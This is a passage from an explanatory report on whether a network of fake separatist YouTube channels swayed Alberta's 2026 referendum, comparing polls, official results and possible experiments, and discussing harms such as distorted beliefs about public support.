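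Gilmore writes that it is unclear who was behind the sites. The headline calls them "US-linked", and the National Observer found several unexplained connections, but there is no reported link to the YouTube channels.

### The polls and the vote

If the videos had caused a large shift in opinion towards secession, the polls should show it. The channels closed in late April or early May 2026, so the later figures below describe opinion after that.

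| Date in 2026 | Source and question | For leaving, or for starting the process | For staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ipsos, on leaving | 28% | Not given |
| February | Angus Reid, on leaving | 29% | 65% |
| May | Angus Reid, on the October question | 35% | 60% |
| May | Angus Reid, on a simple choice to leave or stay | Not given | 67% |
| Later in the year | Ipsos, on leaving | 18% | Not given |
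| 19 October | Official result | 25.1% | 74.9% |

When Angus Reid asked Albertans a simple question about leaving or staying, 65% chose staying in February and 67% in May. By September, roughly two thirds still told pollsters they would vote to stay.

The fall in the Ipsos figures after January does not show that YouTube changed opinion by closing the channels. In August, Angus Reid Institute (2026) found that support for both sides had been stable over time, so the two pollsters disagree about whether opinion moved at all. Even if it did, Smith had announced a vote in the meantime and people had begun to think about a real choice. Either could have mattered more than the loss of 20 YouTube channels.

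Elections Alberta confirmed the referendum result on 29 October. *Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) reports 1,556,316 votes for remaining in Canada and 520,233 for starting the process towards a binding referendum. Turnout was 70.4%. Of the ten questions, the one on separation and one on proof of citizenship for voters had the highest turnout, according to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (Chong, 2026).

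The videos cannot plausibly have decided the outcome. They promoted the side that lost, so they could have been decisive only by driving people to vote to remain in Canada. They would have had to do that to more than 518,000 voters, a third of everyone who chose to remain.

The vote result does not show whether the videos had an effect, because nobody knows how Albertans would have voted without them. If they persuaded one voter in a hundred, about 20,800 people, to choose the separation process, the separatist share would have been 24.1% without them instead of 25.1%. The separatists would have lost heavily either way. The channels had also been closed for more than five months by the vote, so some of any effect had probably faded, and both sides had campaigned for about a year.

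The separatist vote is also hard to interpret. In August, two in five "leave" voters told Angus Reid that their vote was meant to send a message to Ottawa. If the same was true in October, about 208,000 of the 520,233 "leave" voters were sending a message, although some of them may also have wanted to leave. The network spent far more time on resentment of Ottawa than on annexation, so any voters it influenced could easily be among those 208,000.

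Local results don't isolate the videos' effect either. The share voting for the separation process was 45.2% in Drayton Valley–Devon, a district southwest of Edmonton, 42% in Lac Ste. Anne–Parkland and 40.5% in West Yellowhead. People in these places may have watched more of the videos, but they may also already have been more separatist, and so more likely to watch. Comparing views by district with the result alone would mostly show where separatists live, but YouTube could compare views with the change in each district's opinion over the year.

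The petition was easier to influence than the referendum. Its organisers needed signatures from a committed minority rather than a majority of voters, and they collected them between January and early May 2026, while the channels were still publishing. The verified total was 44,865 above the threshold, so the videos would have had to prompt about one signature in five to make the difference. That still seems unlikely, but 44,865 signatures is far fewer than 518,000 votes. No one appears to have asked the people who signed whether they had seen the videos.

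### How to test for persuasion

A survey of people who had watched the channels would not show whether the videos had changed their minds. If it found that 60% of viewers wanted independence, compared with 25% of other Albertans, the whole difference could exist because people who already wanted independence were more likely to click on a video that promised it.

Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They could randomly assign some Albertans to watch several of the network's videos and others to watch videos on an unrelated subject, then ask both groups how they would vote. They would need to ask again some weeks later, because an effect that fades within days matters much less in a referendum held months afterwards. A third group could watch a real Albertan separatist, and comparing it with the first group would help separate the effect of the network's fabrications from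 that of ordinary separatist argument.

Detecting a small change in opinion requires a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for secession from 25% to 26%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 30,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take only about 1,250 per group. A study with a few hundred participants could therefore find no significant effect and still miss a shift that would matter in a close vote.

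Even a large experiment might not reproduce what happened on YouTube. Participants would have to watch videos that most of them would normally scroll past, which could exaggerate the effect on the public. They might also watch for only an afternoon, while regular viewers watched for months, which could understate the effect on those viewers. Many regular viewers were probably already angry with Ottawa. For them, the realistic danger is that the videos turned a mild complaint into a firm belief, and a question about how they would vote might not detect that.

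No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on the network's videos. Whether they changed any votes is unknown, though the polls make a large effect on Albertans as a whole unlikely.

### Harm apart from votes

A viewer can keep the same opinion about secession and still be misled about what other people think. The narrator's invented figure of 65% support was more than twice the share separatists won in October. A federalist who believed it might have thought the argument was already lost, and a separatist might have expected to win easily.

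DisinfoWatch found a similar theme on the pro-Kremlin Pravda websites, which repeatedly portrayed separatism as popular and foreign recognition of an independent Alberta as plausible. The lopsided online debate among real Albertans also made separatism look popular, so a viewer who looked for confirmation of the fake poll could have found plenty of it.

This kind of error may do its damage after the vote, when someone who expected 65% and saw 25% could decide that the polls had been wrong or that the count was rigged. Only 59% of those surveyed for *Alberta's Referendum, Online* were confident that Elections Alberta would run the vote fairly. Blaming the videos for that figure would require better evidence, because Albertans had other reasons for doubt, including a real misuse of the voters' list. But an electoral agency with that little trust would find it hard to correct a false belief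 about how most people meant to vote.

DisinfoWatch's researchers also warned that false stories before the referendum might concern ballot counting, voter eligibility and voting by non-citizens, according to Narcity's *Alberta separatism disinformation on rise*. A viewer who already believed that Ottawa was hiding the scale of support for independence would presumably have found such stories easier to accept.

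The fakes also harmed real separatists. The September study says people frequently accuse the genuine independence movement of being a foreign creation, and calls this "unfortunate and undeserved". More than half a million Albertans voted for the separation process, so the movement has real support beyond the 20 YouTube channels. But once the public knows that some Albertan voices are fake, opponents can dismiss real ones without answering their arguments. Similarly, after the exposure of Tenet Media, Canadians online used the hashtag #PierrePutin to tie the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, to the scheme, though CDMRN found no evidence of such a link.

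News organisations face a similar problem. A viewer who later learned of the deception might reasonably trust the Canadian Reporter less, but might also lose some trust in the broadcasters whose footage it used. No one has measured whether that happened.

If much of the audience was American, the videos may have had some of their effect in the United States. An American who heard that most Albertans wanted to leave Canada or join the United States had little reason to doubt it and no local knowledge to check it against. That person couldn't vote in Alberta's referendum but could support American politicians who wanted to encourage secession, believing that this would help Albertans.
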